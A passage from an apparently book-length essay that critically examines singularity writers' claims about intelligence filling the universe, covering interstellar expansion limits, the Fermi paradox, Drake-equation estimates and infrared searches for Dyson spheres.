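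(4/3)π × 200³ ÷ 250 ≈ 130,000 stars

That is a factor of about 10⁵ over the solar system alone. A thousandfold increase every decade would have given a factor of 10⁶⁰ in the same time.

Each doubling also takes longer than the last. A sphere has to become 26 percent wider to double its volume, so each doubling takes 26 percent of the time that has already passed. After 200 years the next doubling takes 52 years, and after 10,000 years it takes 2,600. Growth in the Milky Way would be even slower, because the galaxy is a disc. After several centuries the expansion reaches the top and bottom of the disc and has to continue mostly sideways, so the number of stars reached grows roughly as the square of the elapsed time. Once the galaxy is full, the expansion has to cross about 2.5 million light-years to reach the next large one.

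Kurzweil expects the exponential growth of computing to reach a limit in the twenty-second century. He still thinks somebody will probably get around the speed of light within a couple of hundred years, though he admits this is speculation. His short timetable for filling the universe with intelligence depends entirely on that happening. Moravec's expanding region of computation doesn't depend on it, because the region grows slower than light and has no completion date.

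### Nanobots first, software later

Kurzweil thinks intelligence will be almost entirely nonbiological by then, so he does not expect people to make the journey. He thinks a civilization can spread by sending out trillions of nanobots, robots a few thousandths of a millimetre across or smaller. A few reach another planetary system, find carbon and other materials, and build copies of themselves. The new colony then receives most of its software as a signal from home, which travels at the speed of light and weighs nothing. The nanobots could instead carry the software with them, divided among billions of devices, and an established colony could catch later arrivals as they fly past.

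Sending a small builder and a large file takes much less energy than sending a spaceship full of settlers. But Kurzweil too quickly dismisses the objection that anything moving at nearly light speed will hit gas and dust. He replies that the critics are still thinking about big, fragile organisms. That answers the worry about crushing the passengers, but nanobots can hit things too. He also doesn't explain how the first nanobots would stop. A nanobot one thousandth of a millimetre across, moving at 99 percent of light speed, has about as much energy as a pistol bullet, and it would have to lose that energy without vaporizing.

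### Ways around the speed of light

Kurzweil himself rules out some of the candidates. One is quantum entanglement, in which measurements on two distant particles give matching random results. In an experiment in Geneva, photons seven miles apart gave the same result at a pair of glass plates. Kurzweil points out that neither side can control the result, so the link transmits only randomness. Nobody has since found a way to send a message with it, and doing so is impossible under standard quantum theory.

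He considers wormholes, hypothetical tunnels between distant parts of space, more promising. In 1988 the physicist Kip Thorne and two colleagues described how an advanced civilization might hold one open and move one of its ends. In Thorne's example, a ship takes that end to the star Vega, 25 light-years away, at 99.995 percent of light speed. Time on the ship passes a hundred times more slowly than on Earth, so the trip takes three months by the ship's clocks. Because time at the two ends stays synchronized through the wormhole, someone on Earth could also step through after three months and come out at Vega.

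No one has found any evidence of wormholes. Keeping one open requires negative energy, which quantum physics seems to allow only in tiny amounts. Wormholes of this kind would also speed up Kurzweil's timetable less than he suggests. The traveller who steps out at Vega after three months arrives 25 years in the future by Earth's calendar, because the ship still had to fly there. Likewise, the first machines to reach a galaxy a billion light-years away would arrive a billion years from now, however short the wait felt at home. To fill the universe by 2200 in the ordinary sense, a civilization would need wormholes that are already in place. Kurzweil cites two physicists who think the early universe might have left many of them behind.

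Kurzweil's other suggestion is to change the speed of light. He cites a report that it had changed by 4.5 parts in 10⁸ over two billion years. He also cites a 2001 study of quasars by the astronomer John Webb, who found signs of a change in the fine-structure constant, which depends partly on the speed of light. Later comparisons of atomic clocks have found no drift in that constant to within about one part in 10¹⁷ a year, although they test only the present. The reported change is also far too small to help, since an increase of 4.5 parts in 10⁸ would shorten a billion-year journey by only 45 years. Kurzweil hopes that future engineers could amplify it, but nobody has proposed how.

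Both suggestions rest on Kurzweil's general argument that intelligence overrules what he calls the "dumb" forces of nature. In the talk, he predicts that when the next big asteroid comes, people will see it and knock it off course. This looks like a good prediction so far, since NASA's DART spacecraft shifted the orbit of a small asteroid in 2022. But DART relied on the known laws of motion, whereas travelling faster than light would require those laws to be incomplete in a particular way that allows it. Kurzweil says that a vast intelligence will find shortcuts if they exist, which is plausible, but its intelligence would make no difference if there are none.

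### Computation in an accelerating universe

The expansion of the universe sets a further limit. In the late 1990s astronomers found that this expansion is speeding up, and they call the unknown cause dark energy. The physicists Krauss and Starkman, in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), asked how much computing any civilization could ever do under those conditions. If dark energy stays constant, the distance between faraway galaxies will eventually grow exponentially, as

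a(t) = a₀e^(Ht)

where a is the scale of the universe and H is its rate of expansion. In such a universe, anything more than c/H away, about 14 billion light-years, recedes faster than light, and nothing sent from here can ever reach it.

They imagine a civilization that tries to collect as much energy as possible. It sends out a shell of self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines turn the matter they find into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam it home. Because the beam has to get back, only matter within half the horizon distance counts, and that is one eighth of the volume. The expansion also stretches the returning light, which leaves on average one eighth of its energy. The civilization therefore collects

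1/8 × 1/8 = 1/64

of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. This treats dark energy as already completely dominant, and a correction for the matter in the universe today would roughly double the figure.

Next they calculate how many bits the collected energy could process. By their figures, the horizon of an accelerating universe gives off faint radiation at around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees above absolute zero, and a computer can get colder than that only by using energy. At that temperature, processing one bit takes at least 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules, so all the collected energy could process at most 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits over the rest of time.

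Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years in any civilization. Six hundred years at one doubling every 18 months is 400 doublings, a factor of about 10¹²⁰. Kurzweil assumes faster growth, a thousandfold every decade. If each calculation used one of the available bits, a civilization that started with 10²⁶ cps and grew at that rate would use them all in about 290 years, just before the universe would be full by Kurzweil's calculation.

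A civilization could also leave the computers where the matter is and have them send home only the results. But a computer 5.6 billion light-years away would have just under 6 billion years to work before it was too late for its answer to reach home, and one 7 billion light-years away would have no time. In total, this method processes only about a sixth as many bits.

The budget limits what one place can collect, so distant regions could still fill up with intelligence of their own. But if the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating, those regions will permanently lose contact with one another. Even if every atom computed, the universe would split into separate minds instead of one that "wakes up" as a whole, as Kurzweil imagines.

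One possible way out is reversible computing, which *The Beginning and the End* (2013) calls "highly promising" for a civilization that wants to last forever. People might use it to run a simulated universe on a lump of matter as it drifts into increasingly empty space. But erasing is the one operation that can't be reversible, and a mind with finite memory that never erases anything will eventually run out of room for new thoughts.

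Freeman Dyson had proposed that life could last forever by thinking ever more slowly and hibernating between periods of thought. When Krauss and Starkman criticized the idea in 2000, he answered that it would still work with analog computers, whose signals vary smoothly instead of in steps. But *The Beginning and the End* cites Dyson's own point that hibernation fails if the universe's expansion keeps accelerating. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) explains that this is because living things have to get rid of waste heat, and they have nowhere to put it once they are as cold as the space around them.

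The limits also depend on dark energy being constant, and it may not be. Krauss and Starkman find that the limits become much tighter if dark energy grows stronger. If it fades and the acceleration stops, their horizon disappears and the limit no longer applies. In 2024 and 2025, the DESI galaxy survey reported hints, but not yet proof, that dark energy is weakening. Even if it is, the acceleration might never stop.

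### Six hours of sunlight

In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), both at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, asked a more practical question than Kurzweil had. They wanted to know what resources it would take, using only known physics, to send a self-copying machine to every galaxy still within reach. They assumed that people will eventually be able to do anything nature already does, and to automate any task they can do.

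Their machine weighs 30 grams. An acorn weighs about a gram and can build an oak, which then makes more acorns, so they thought 30 grams was reasonable for something that also needs arms and an artificial intelligence. Data would add almost nothing to the weight. They used an estimate that a gram of diamond, storing bits as two kinds of carbon atom, could hold about twenty times all the data in the human world. Their upper limit was a 500-tonne machine from a cautious 1980 design.

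Most of the launch mass is fuel for stopping. The launcher stays behind, but each probe has to carry this fuel with it, and the amount rises steeply with speed. To stop the 30-gram machine from half the speed of light, a probe with a fission rocket has to weigh 31 tonnes. It has to weigh 32 million tonnes to stop from 80 percent of light speed, and more than Jupiter to stop from 99 percent. Armstrong and Sandberg therefore paired each type of rocket with a speed it could handle. The last column of the table shows how long the Sun would need to power all the launches.

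| Rocket for slowing down | Speed (share of light speed) | Mass of each probe | Galaxies in reach | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 2 hours 20 minutes |
| None (the expansion of the universe slows the probe) | 99% | 1 kg | 4.1 billion | 24 minutes |

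To capture the Sun's light, they would take Mercury apart and use the material to build a swarm of mirrors and solar collectors around the Sun. The work would start with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. Each batch of collectors would power the mining for the next, and Mercury would be completely dismantled in 31 years. With the 500-tonne machine, the launches would take between about 750 and 11,400 years. Each probe that arrived would build its own swarm and send machines to the stars of its new galaxy, so two or three generations would reach nearly every star.

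The paper's title makes this sound easier than it is. Six hours of the Sun's full output is about as much energy as humanity would use in 14 billion years at its present rate. The six hours also don't include a long trip before launch. The Milky Way contains so much dust that the probes might have to start from bases a few thousand parsecs away. A parsec is 3.26 light-years, so building those bases could take 10,000 years or more, though that delay hardly matters on this scale.

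"Eternity in Six Hours" calls the fuel efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies its weakest assumptions. The plan is to send 40 of the fastest probes to each galaxy, because about one in 30 is expected to survive the longest trips. The chance of survival falls exponentially with the amount of dust. If there were ten times as much dust, each of the farthest galaxies would need hundreds of trillions of probes.

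The results also change the answer to Kurzweil's question. If the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating and there are no shortcuts, a civilization that starts from Earth will never fill the universe. By the paper's count, the visible universe has about 170 billion bright galaxies. The probes can reach 2.4 percent of them, or a few billion, at 99 percent of light speed, and less than 0.1 percent at half the speed of light. The expansion carries the others away too fast for the probes to reach them.

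They assume only that self-copying machines and artificial intelligence will arrive some time in the next few millennia, so their project doesn't depend on a singularity in 2045 either. Starting a thousand years late would put fewer than a thousand of the 4.1 billion galaxies out of reach.

Armstrong and Sandberg also give reasons for expanding that, unlike Kurzweil's argument, don't require an endless demand for computation. Some groups within a civilization will want to settle the universe, and others will want to escape its rulers. The rulers might then send probes everywhere first, to keep out fugitives and rival civilizations. A civilization with these motives would spread through the universe but wouldn't necessarily fill it with intelligence. Armstrong and Sandberg describe "police probes" that could sit quietly in every galaxy and leave almost all of its matter untouched.

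They then ran the calculation backwards to find how many galaxies could have sent probes to the Milky Way by now. For probes that left two billion years ago at half the speed of light, the answer is about 2.6 million galaxies. For probes that left five billion years ago at 99 percent of light speed, it is 388 million.

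## After 2001: What the writers concluded from a silent sky

Astronomers have found no sign of machines from other galaxies or from elsewhere in ours. De Garis, Kurzweil and the futurist John Smart each offered an explanation, starting from much the same premise about how old other civilizations must be.

On this premise, a species needs only a few centuries to get from its first radio to machines that surpass it. Civilizations should differ in age by millions or billions of years, however, because stars with planets were forming long before the Sun. Almost any civilization older than humanity's has therefore had time to become artificial. De Garis did the division in *Answering Fermi's Paradox* (2001). With 300 years for the biological phase and three billion years for the range of ages, it comes to

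300 ÷ 3,000,000,000 = 1 in 10,000,000

The astronomers Seth Shostak and Martin Rees and the historian Steven Dick have also used this argument.

The argument depends much less on the date of the singularity than on whether species build such machines and whether the machines last. Even if the change took 30,000 years instead of 300, only one older civilization in 100,000 would still be biological. The machines don't have to last in most cases. If 99 of every 100 species destroy themselves within 300 years of their first radio, and the machines of the remaining one survive for a million years, the hundred species together produce at most 30,000 years of biological civilization and a million years of machine civilization. About 97 percent of the civilizations existing at any moment would then be artificial. That share drops to zero if machines never outlast their makers, and humans, the only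 species we can check, haven't finished the change.

### De Garis: artilects with better things to do

De Garis first published his answer on Kurzweil's website in March 2001. He reasoned that life must be common because the laws of physics and chemistry are the same everywhere. In his account, many species had a head start of billions of years on the solar system, and those that learned to build artilects did so quickly. The artilects then left their home planets, partly to look for artilects more advanced than themselves. To an artilect, talking to a biological creature would be like a person talking to a rock. Any artilects that wanted to try would have countless species to choose from. He concluded that this is why nobody contacts humanity, although the galaxy may be full of artilects.

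The opening step is weak. Universal laws mean that life has the same odds on identical planets, but those odds can still be low, just as every lottery ticket is subject to the same rules and nearly all of them lose.

Boredom also explains only why artilects would not contact us. De Garis had suggested that they might go into space for resources. If they did, they would leave traces wherever they mined or collected starlight, whatever they thought of the inhabitants. The solar system would look untouched only if artilects were uninterested in its matter and sunlight as well as its people.

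De Garis thought the chance of receiving a radio signal from another species was virtually zero because the radio phase is so short. But that chance also depends on the number of species, which he took to be enormous. If a billion species in the Milky Way had developed radio over the past three billion years, about a hundred would now be in their first 300 years of using it.

He later found a way to explain the missing traces. As Centauri Dreams' *SETI at the Particle Level* (2014) describes, he became interested in computers with parts a femtometre across, roughly the size of a proton. Such parts are a million times smaller in each direction than those of nanotechnology, so 10¹⁸ times as many fit into the same space. Signals between them also arrive a million times sooner:

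10¹⁸ × 10⁶ = 10²⁴

De Garis concluded that very old civilizations would have shrunk themselves to gain this trillion-trillion-fold improvement, and that whole civilizations might live in a space no larger than a proton. He proposed a Search for Infra Particle Intelligence and wondered why all particles of a given type are identical.

A proton can hold too little information to be a plausible home for a civilization. In 1981 the physicist Jacob Bekenstein calculated the most information a sphere of a given radius and energy can hold. For a proton the limit is about 36 bits, less than five letters of ordinary text. Particles of the same kind are also identical, which is further evidence against civilizations inside them. Two electrons in an atom can't be in exactly the same state, which is why atoms have the structure they do. If electrons contained different civilizations, their states would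 differ, and far more of them could occupy the lowest energy level, which would make chemistry unrecognizable. A larger lump of matter as dense as a proton could hold much more information, but nobody knows how to stop it flying apart outside a neutron star.

### Kurzweil: nobody else is there

Kurzweil agreed that the biological phase is brief but drew the opposite conclusion. In his 2002 talk, he began with what he called the SETI assumption, which is that with so many planets, millions or billions of them must have produced intelligent life, even if the chance on each is tiny. Some of those civilizations must be far older than humanity's. Within a few centuries of building its first machines, each would have filled its region with intelligence and begun to expand. Millions of them should therefore be visible, but none is. He predicted that SETI would fail because there is probably nobody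 to find.

In the 2005 book he estimated that a civilization needs one or at most two centuries to get from radio to type II. He called his conclusion likely but not certain, and he wanted the searches to continue because finding nobody would be as important as finding somebody.

If there is a way around the speed of light, as he hopes, the silence is harder to explain. A search could otherwise find only civilizations close enough for their light to have reached Earth, but with a shortcut, a single old civilization anywhere in the universe could already be here. The silence is therefore evidence against shortcuts, other civilizations, or both.

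Kurzweil also worked through two examples of the Drake equation, which Frank Drake wrote in 1961 to estimate how many civilizations in the Milky Way are broadcasting by radio. The equation multiplies the number of stars by a series of fractions and averages.

| Factor | Optimistic | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Stars in the Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10¹¹ |
| Share of stars with planets | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Habitable planets per star with planets | 2 | 0.1 |
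| Share of those where life begins | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Share of those where intelligence evolves | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| Share of those that develop radio | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Share of the universe's age spent broadcasting | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ |
| **Civilizations broadcasting now** | **1,250,000** | **1.25** |

Four changes, by factors of 20, 50, 10 and 100, together change the estimate by a factor of a million. Kurzweil reasonably took this to show mainly how uncertain such estimates are.

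But Kurzweil's cautious example still clashes with his conclusion. It estimates that 1.25 million species in the Milky Way have ever developed radio, then cuts this to 1.25 broadcasting now by assuming that the average civilization broadcasts for 10,000 years out of ten billion. On his theory, though, these species turn into machines and spread instead of falling silent. If only one in a thousand did so, 1,250 expanding civilizations would have started in this galaxy. The example gives one radio species for every 80,000 stars. For humanity to be the only one in the galaxy, the figure has to be about one in 100 billion, so life or intelligence must be over a million times rarer than the example implies.

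### How rare could life be?

Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018) that nobody knows enough to rule out intelligent life being very rare. They attributed the paradox to using a single number for each term in the Drake equation, as if its value were certain.

They illustrate this with an invented example. Nine factors multiply to give the chance of intelligent life at each star, and all anyone knows is that each factor lies between 0 and 0.2. Using the middle value of 0.1 for all nine gives a chance of one in a billion. In a galaxy of 100 billion stars, that means about 100 civilizations on average, and the chance of an empty galaxy is less than 10⁻⁴³. If a computer draws each factor at random from its range, many times over, the galaxy is empty in 21 percent of the trials. The average is still 100 civilizations, but a few very crowded galaxies raise it,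 and in half the trials the expected number is below about nine.

Before accounting for the silent sky, they used their own estimates for the real equation and found a 52 percent chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way and a 38 percent chance that it is alone in the observable universe. Radio searches of a thousand stars would raise the Milky Way figure only to 53 percent. The apparent absence of any settlement in this part of the galaxy, which is essentially Kurzweil's evidence, raises it to as much as 99.6 percent, and the figure for the observable universe to 85 percent.

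The weak point is the range they allow for the origin of life. Their middle guess is generous, at one origin per habitable planet, but the standard deviation is 50 orders of magnitude, and that width largely determines the result. It puts about 41 percent of the distribution below one origin per 100 billion planets. A standard deviation of five orders of magnitude would put only 1.4 percent there.

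They defend the width with chemistry. If life can begin only when a long molecule assembles by chance, the odds fall exponentially with the molecule's length, so modest uncertainty about the length becomes enormous uncertainty about the odds. This is a good reason to allow for extreme rarity, but the figure of 50 is still a judgement. Kurzweil's conclusion is therefore defensible, although a single discovery of life that began independently, on Mars for example, would badly weaken it.

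### Could they all be hiding?

Kurzweil considered whether the others might have chosen to stay invisible. He could believe that of one civilization, but not of billions.

If the civilizations choose independently, he is right. If each of a billion civilizations had a 99.9 percent chance of staying hidden, about a million would still be visible. For even a 50 percent chance of seeing none, each civilization's chance of being visible could be no more than about one in 1.4 billion.

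The argument doesn't work against a cause that affects all civilizations at once. Sandberg and colleagues distinguish such a cause from independent failures in their calculation. Suppose someone considers a crowded universe and an empty one equally likely, and sees a 10 percent chance that something makes every advanced civilization invisible. After looking at a silent sky, this person should still give the crowded universe a 9 percent chance, whether it contains a thousand civilizations or a trillion. Without the possibility of a common cause, that chance would be practically zero.

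The silence could have a common political cause. If the first civilization to settle a galaxy kept all the later ones quiet, their silence would come from one decision instead of millions. Armstrong and Sandberg's "police probes" could enforce that decision, though each galaxy would need its own probes or some sent from another galaxy.

Smart's transcension hypothesis proposes a cause that would apply to every advanced civilization. Computers have improved mainly by packing more computation into less space and matter, and Smart expects this to continue until civilizations compute at densities near those of a black hole. By then, in his view, they would find more of interest in their own computers than among the stars, so they wouldn't expand. In Kurzweil's account of the idea, they create a new universe where complexity can keep growing, and in effect leave this one. Smart regards this as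 a stage of development that every advanced civilization goes through, a bit like puberty, rather than a choice. Kurzweil reports the idea without a specific reply, and his point about billions of separate decisions doesn't address it.

Smart's extrapolation is at least as natural as Kurzweil's, but the limit Lloyd calculated depends on energy, not density. Compressing a kilogram of matter shortens the delays inside the computer but doesn't let it perform more operations per second. A civilization that has reached that limit must fetch more matter to compute more, unless it can move to a new universe, and nobody knows whether that is possible.

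Transcension also has to apply to everyone within each civilization. Even a strong tendency to turn inward isn't enough, because a single group that stayed behind to build self-copying machines could fill the galaxy.

### Is humanity in the lead?

Kurzweil saw that his conclusion looked very unlikely, since it puts one random planet ahead of all the others. He answered with the anthropic principle. The laws of physics seem improbably well suited to life, but if they didn't allow life, nobody would exist to notice. In the same way, he argued, humanity is in the lead, and if it weren't, nobody would be having this discussion.

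Kurzweil's argument explains why humans exist but not why nobody came earlier. A universe without life has no observers, but humans could exist even if they were the thousandth civilization to arise. If a billion civilizations arise in random order, the chance that a particular one comes first is one in a billion, and its members' existence doesn't improve those odds.

A silent sky is compatible with the idea that intelligence will fill the universe if early civilizations prevent later ones from arising. If expanding machines take over every planet they reach, no new species will evolve there. Any species that does evolve must do so in a region nobody has reached yet, so its first astronomers will find the neighbourhood empty.

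Hanson, who had debated prediction with Vinge in 1998, turned this idea into a model with three co-authors in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021). In the model, aliens are loud if they expand fast, last long and visibly change the regions they occupy, and quiet otherwise.

The model starts from the observation that humans seem to have appeared early. Evolution may have had to get through several hard steps, each unlikely to happen within a planet's lifetime. If there were six, the chance of completing them grows with the sixth power of time, so a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Some dim stars will shine for trillions of years, and the universe is only 13.8 billion years old. Almost all advanced life should therefore appear long after today, unless loud aliens fill the universe much sooner. If they do, species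 like humans must appear early or never.

The model has three parameters: the number of hard steps, the rate at which loud civilizations appear, and the speed at which they expand. Hanson and his co-authors estimate the first from the history of life on Earth, the second by assuming that humanity appeared at a typical time for a civilization, and the third from the absence of any visible loud aliens. They think they know each to within about a factor of four. They estimate that loud civilizations already control 40 to 50 percent of the universe and that humanity's descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to two billion years. If so, humanity is ahead in its own region but far behind civilizations elsewhere, so it isn't in the lead in Kurzweil's sense.

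High speed explains how so much of the universe could be full without anyone here noticing. If a civilization's machines travel at half the speed of light, they have reached only an eighth of the volume that light from the start of their expansion has reached, and astronomers in the other 87.5 percent could see them coming. At 99 percent of light speed, astronomers could see them coming in only 3 percent of that volume. The machines have already reached the rest, and no new astronomers will evolve there.

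The model also counts against de Garis's idea that artilects are common but unnoticed. By its estimates, even one other quiet civilization could have existed in the Milky Way only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilizations ever turn loud.

Critics can question several of the model's inputs. Dim stars often produce violent flares, and if complex life can't survive near them, humans look much less early. The model also treats humanity as a random draw from all civilizations at its stage, and anyone who rejects that assumption may not find humanity's early date puzzling. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) challenges the assumption that expansion is easy to see. If machine industry can spread quietly, we can learn little from an empty-looking sky about how fast anyone is expanding. The repaired argument is logically sound, but its numbers are based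 only on one planet's history and the fact that we haven't seen any other civilizations.

### The heat of other galaxies

Astronomers can look for such civilizations without waiting for a message. A civilization that captures starlight can't destroy the energy it uses, so it eventually has to give off the same power as heat. The Sun shines most strongly at a wavelength of about 0.5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre), while solar collectors at room temperature would glow at around 10 micrometres, in the infrared. In 1960 Freeman Dyson suggested looking for this glow, and a shell or swarm of collectors around a star is now called a Dyson sphere. Reversible computers might need less energy, but a civilization using them would still have to give off whatever energy it collected.

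Griffith, Wright and colleagues (2015), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. III*, searched for whole galaxies with this glow. They used data from WISE, a NASA satellite that had mapped the entire sky in the infrared. Among about 100,000 galaxies, they found none in which a civilization could be using more than 85 percent of the starlight, and only a few in which it could be using more than half.

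If a search of N galaxies finds no sign of a civilization, the share of galaxies with a detectable one is below 3/N with 95 percent confidence, because a larger share would have produced at least one detection more than 95 percent of the time. *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies* (2026) uses this rule to set limits on waste heat in nearby galaxies. If a search of 100,000 galaxies finds no civilization using over 85 percent of its galaxy's starlight, the rule implies that fewer than one in about 33,000 galaxies has one.

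The limits are loose because ordinary dusty galaxies and active galactic nuclei also glow in the infrared. An active galactic nucleus is a giant black hole at a galaxy's centre that heats the matter falling towards it. According to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V* (2026), earlier surveys could therefore exclude only civilizations that captured at least 50 to 80 percent of a galaxy's starlight. They would miss a civilization that used a tenth of the starlight in a galaxy like the Milky Way, about the output of ten billion Suns.

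Another search, by the astronomer Brian Lacki, covered about three million galaxies and could have detected a hidden galaxy like the Milky Way up to about 2.3 billion light-years away. Lacki concluded that type III civilizations effectively don't exist in the observable universe. But his limits apply only to galaxies completely covered in very cold material.

Radio provides a separate test. *Artificial Broadcasts as Galactic Populations* (2025) finds that at most about one moderately large galaxy in a million contains a civilization broadcasting with the power of a whole galaxy. This strongly limits how common such broadcasters can be, but it doesn't limit the number of civilizations that have lost interest in radio, as de Garis thought artilects would.

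Sandberg and colleagues calculated how much the survey of 100,000 galaxies should change the estimated chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way. They assumed a 50 percent chance that type III civilizations are possible and a 1 percent chance that any given civilization becomes one. On those assumptions, the result raises the estimate from 52 to 66 percent.

The silent sky does little to settle the argument between the singularity writers, because a galaxy without a glow of waste heat fits all three accounts. Kurzweil and de Garis both predicted that SETI would fail, and Smart's transcended civilizations would also be invisible. A galaxy that did glow with waste heat would refute Kurzweil's belief that humanity is in the lead and Smart's belief that all civilizations leave.

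### Ten stars that looked promising

Astronomers can detect much smaller projects in the Milky Way. Suazo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2024), in *Project Hephaistos*, used data from WISE and two other surveys to examine about five million stars within roughly 1,000 light-years. They looked for stars that gave off excess infrared light with no obvious natural cause, such as the dust around a young star. Seven passed every test. All were M dwarfs, which are small, dim and very common, and the excess infrared made up about 7 to 17 percent of their total light. Later work added three more candidates, and the ten are labelled A to J.

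At these wavelengths, WISE blurs a point of light across 6 to 12 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), so a distant galaxy almost directly behind a star can look like part of it. With five million stars, some overlaps are likely. Circles with a radius of three arcseconds around all the stars would cover about 11 square degrees of sky, so fewer than one suitable galaxy per square degree would be enough to produce seven false alarms.

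Later observations have supported that explanation. In *Background Contamination of the Project Hephaistos Dyson Spheres Candidates* (2024), Ren, Garrett and Siemion reported radio sources close to candidates A, B and G. Their sharper radio images in *High-resolution imaging of the radio source associated with Project Hephaistos* (2025) showed that the source near G is an active galactic nucleus in the background. It is probably a hot dust-obscured galaxy, a rare type whose thick dust hides its visible light and glows strongly in the infrared.

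In *Project Hephaistos*, Korn and colleagues (2026) studied the stars' spectra and found ordinary M dwarfs with no signs of youth, which left the extra infrared unexplained. In *Archival Diagnostics for Potential Background Contaminants of Project Hephaistos Dyson Sphere Candidates*, Ren, Garrett and colleagues (2026) then checked old images of the nine candidates other than G to measure whether the infrared light was centred on the star or slightly to one side. They found strong evidence of a background source for B and C, suggestive evidence for A, and ambiguous evidence for E, F, H and J. Candidates D and I showed no clear sign of one.

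Candidate D soon failed as well. The James Webb Space Telescope observed D and E in the summer of 2025, and Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues published the results in *Project Hephaistos* in July 2026. Each star has a galaxy about one arcsecond from it in the sky. At 5.6 micrometres most of the light comes from the star, but at 10 and 15 micrometres the galaxy is much brighter. A Dyson sphere would have appeared as a single point. D had shown the smallest offset of the nine candidates in the archive study, so a clean result in that study no longer gives much reason for hope about candidate I.

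Even if all ten candidates turn out to have galaxies behind them, Dyson spheres could still exist, because the search covered only about one in 20,000 of the Milky Way's stars. It also discarded stars whose extra infrared had an obvious natural explanation, and a real Dyson sphere could have been among them.

Machines that capture little starlight would escape all of these searches, but a search closer to home might find them. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* mentions a proposal by Paul Davies and Robert Wagner to look for alien artifacts in detailed images of the Moon. The best pictures from lunar orbit show features about half a metre across, so they might reveal an abandoned base or a large mine, but not one of Armstrong and Sandberg's 30-gram machines.

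## 2003 to 2023: How the forecasts reached the public and writers on extraterrestrial machines

The belief that machines soon succeed their makers also spread among people who study extraterrestrial intelligence. Between 2003 and 2023, Steven Dick, Seth Shostak, Paul Davies and Martin Rees argued that any alien minds are probably artificial. They could have taken this belief from Moravec and Kurzweil, whose forecasts reached millions of people in the same years, or from older books in their own field.

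### What the public heard

*Time* probably gave the singularity its largest single audience. Its cover of 21 February 2011 read "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal", at a time when the magazine sold about three million copies a week in the United States. The cover also changed the forecast, since 2045 is a milestone in computing power in Kurzweil's book, and he expected medicine to defeat ageing earlier.

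Ray Kurzweil's publisher bills *The Singularity Is Near* as a *New York Times* bestseller. This means the book sold well for at least a week, but it is weak evidence of total sales.

The Singularity Summit, which ran every year from 2006 to 2012, had a far smaller audience than *Time*. If each of the seven summits had drawn 1,000 people, their combined attendance would have been less than a four-hundredth of the readership of one issue. Singularity University, which Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded in 2008, took about 40 students in its first summer and asked them to plan projects that could help a billion people within ten years. It also sold short courses to executives who wanted to know how new technology would affect their industries. Neither program required a view on the fate of the universe.

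Television coverage emphasized conflict. De Garis appeared on the Discovery Channel and in "Human V2.0", a 2006 episode of the BBC science series *Horizon*. The BBC's publicity for the episode gave 2029 as the date when computers would match the brain, and contrasted the hope of living indefinitely inside a computer with the fear of destruction by ultra-intelligent machines. De Garis's war suited that format better than his Cosmists' reason for risking it, the size and age of the universe, which is harder to show on television.

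Barry Ptolemy's 2009 documentary about Kurzweil, *Transcendent Man*, best preserved the claim that intelligence will fill the universe. It ends with Kurzweil asking whether God exists and answering "not yet". The God he has in mind is the intelligence-saturated universe he had described to Bill Gates in his 2005 book. Williams also included the claim in a review for *Philosophy Now*, *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, writing that Kurzweil expects intelligence to permeate the universe and wake it up.

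Kurzweil often led with immortality. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes his 2024 talk at the South by Southwest festival, in which he predicted "longevity escape velocity". He said that by 2029 medical progress would give a diligent person back a full year of life expectancy for every year that passes, and after that more than a year. He replied "Absolutely" when someone asked whether anyone in the room would live to 500.

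Gaining exactly one year of life expectancy per year would not be enough to make living another 500 years likely. Suppose a person's remaining life expectancy stays at 30 years, with a constant risk of dying of about one in 30 each year. Their chance of living that long is roughly one in 20 million. For an even chance, their remaining life expectancy would have to rise to about 720 years.

Immortality was understandably the more popular subject, since a reader in 2011 could hope to be alive in 2045, while filling even the Milky Way with intelligence would take at least tens of thousands of years.

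The public version also annoyed some people inside the movement. The Canadian magazine Maisonneuve (2010) described how Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute that ran the Summits, politely heckled Kurzweil from the audience at earlier events. Yudkowsky asked whether the singularity would be good or bad and what people could do about it, and Kurzweil had no answer. Yudkowsky complained that Kurzweil used the word "singularity" to sell a continuation of the last century's progress. He thought the real event was frightening and required somebody to intervene.

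This was a little unfair, because Kurzweil expects the rate of progress to keep rising. But Yudkowsky had a point about the message, because people who are told that progress will arrive on schedule have little reason to do anything except stay healthy until then.

### Dick's debt to Moravec and Kurzweil

Of the four writers on extraterrestrial intelligence, Dick relied most openly on the singularity writers. He was a historian of astronomy who became NASA's chief historian. *Bringing Culture to Cosmos* (Dick, 2003) based the case for a postbiological universe on three premises.

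His first premise is that the oldest civilizations could be billions of years old. He allowed a billion years after the Big Bang for Sun-like stars to form and another five billion for intelligence to evolve, which puts the first intelligence about 7.5 billion years ago. His second premise is that technological civilizations last longer than a century, and probably much longer. The third is that culture changes faster than biology and eventually produces minds that biology could not.

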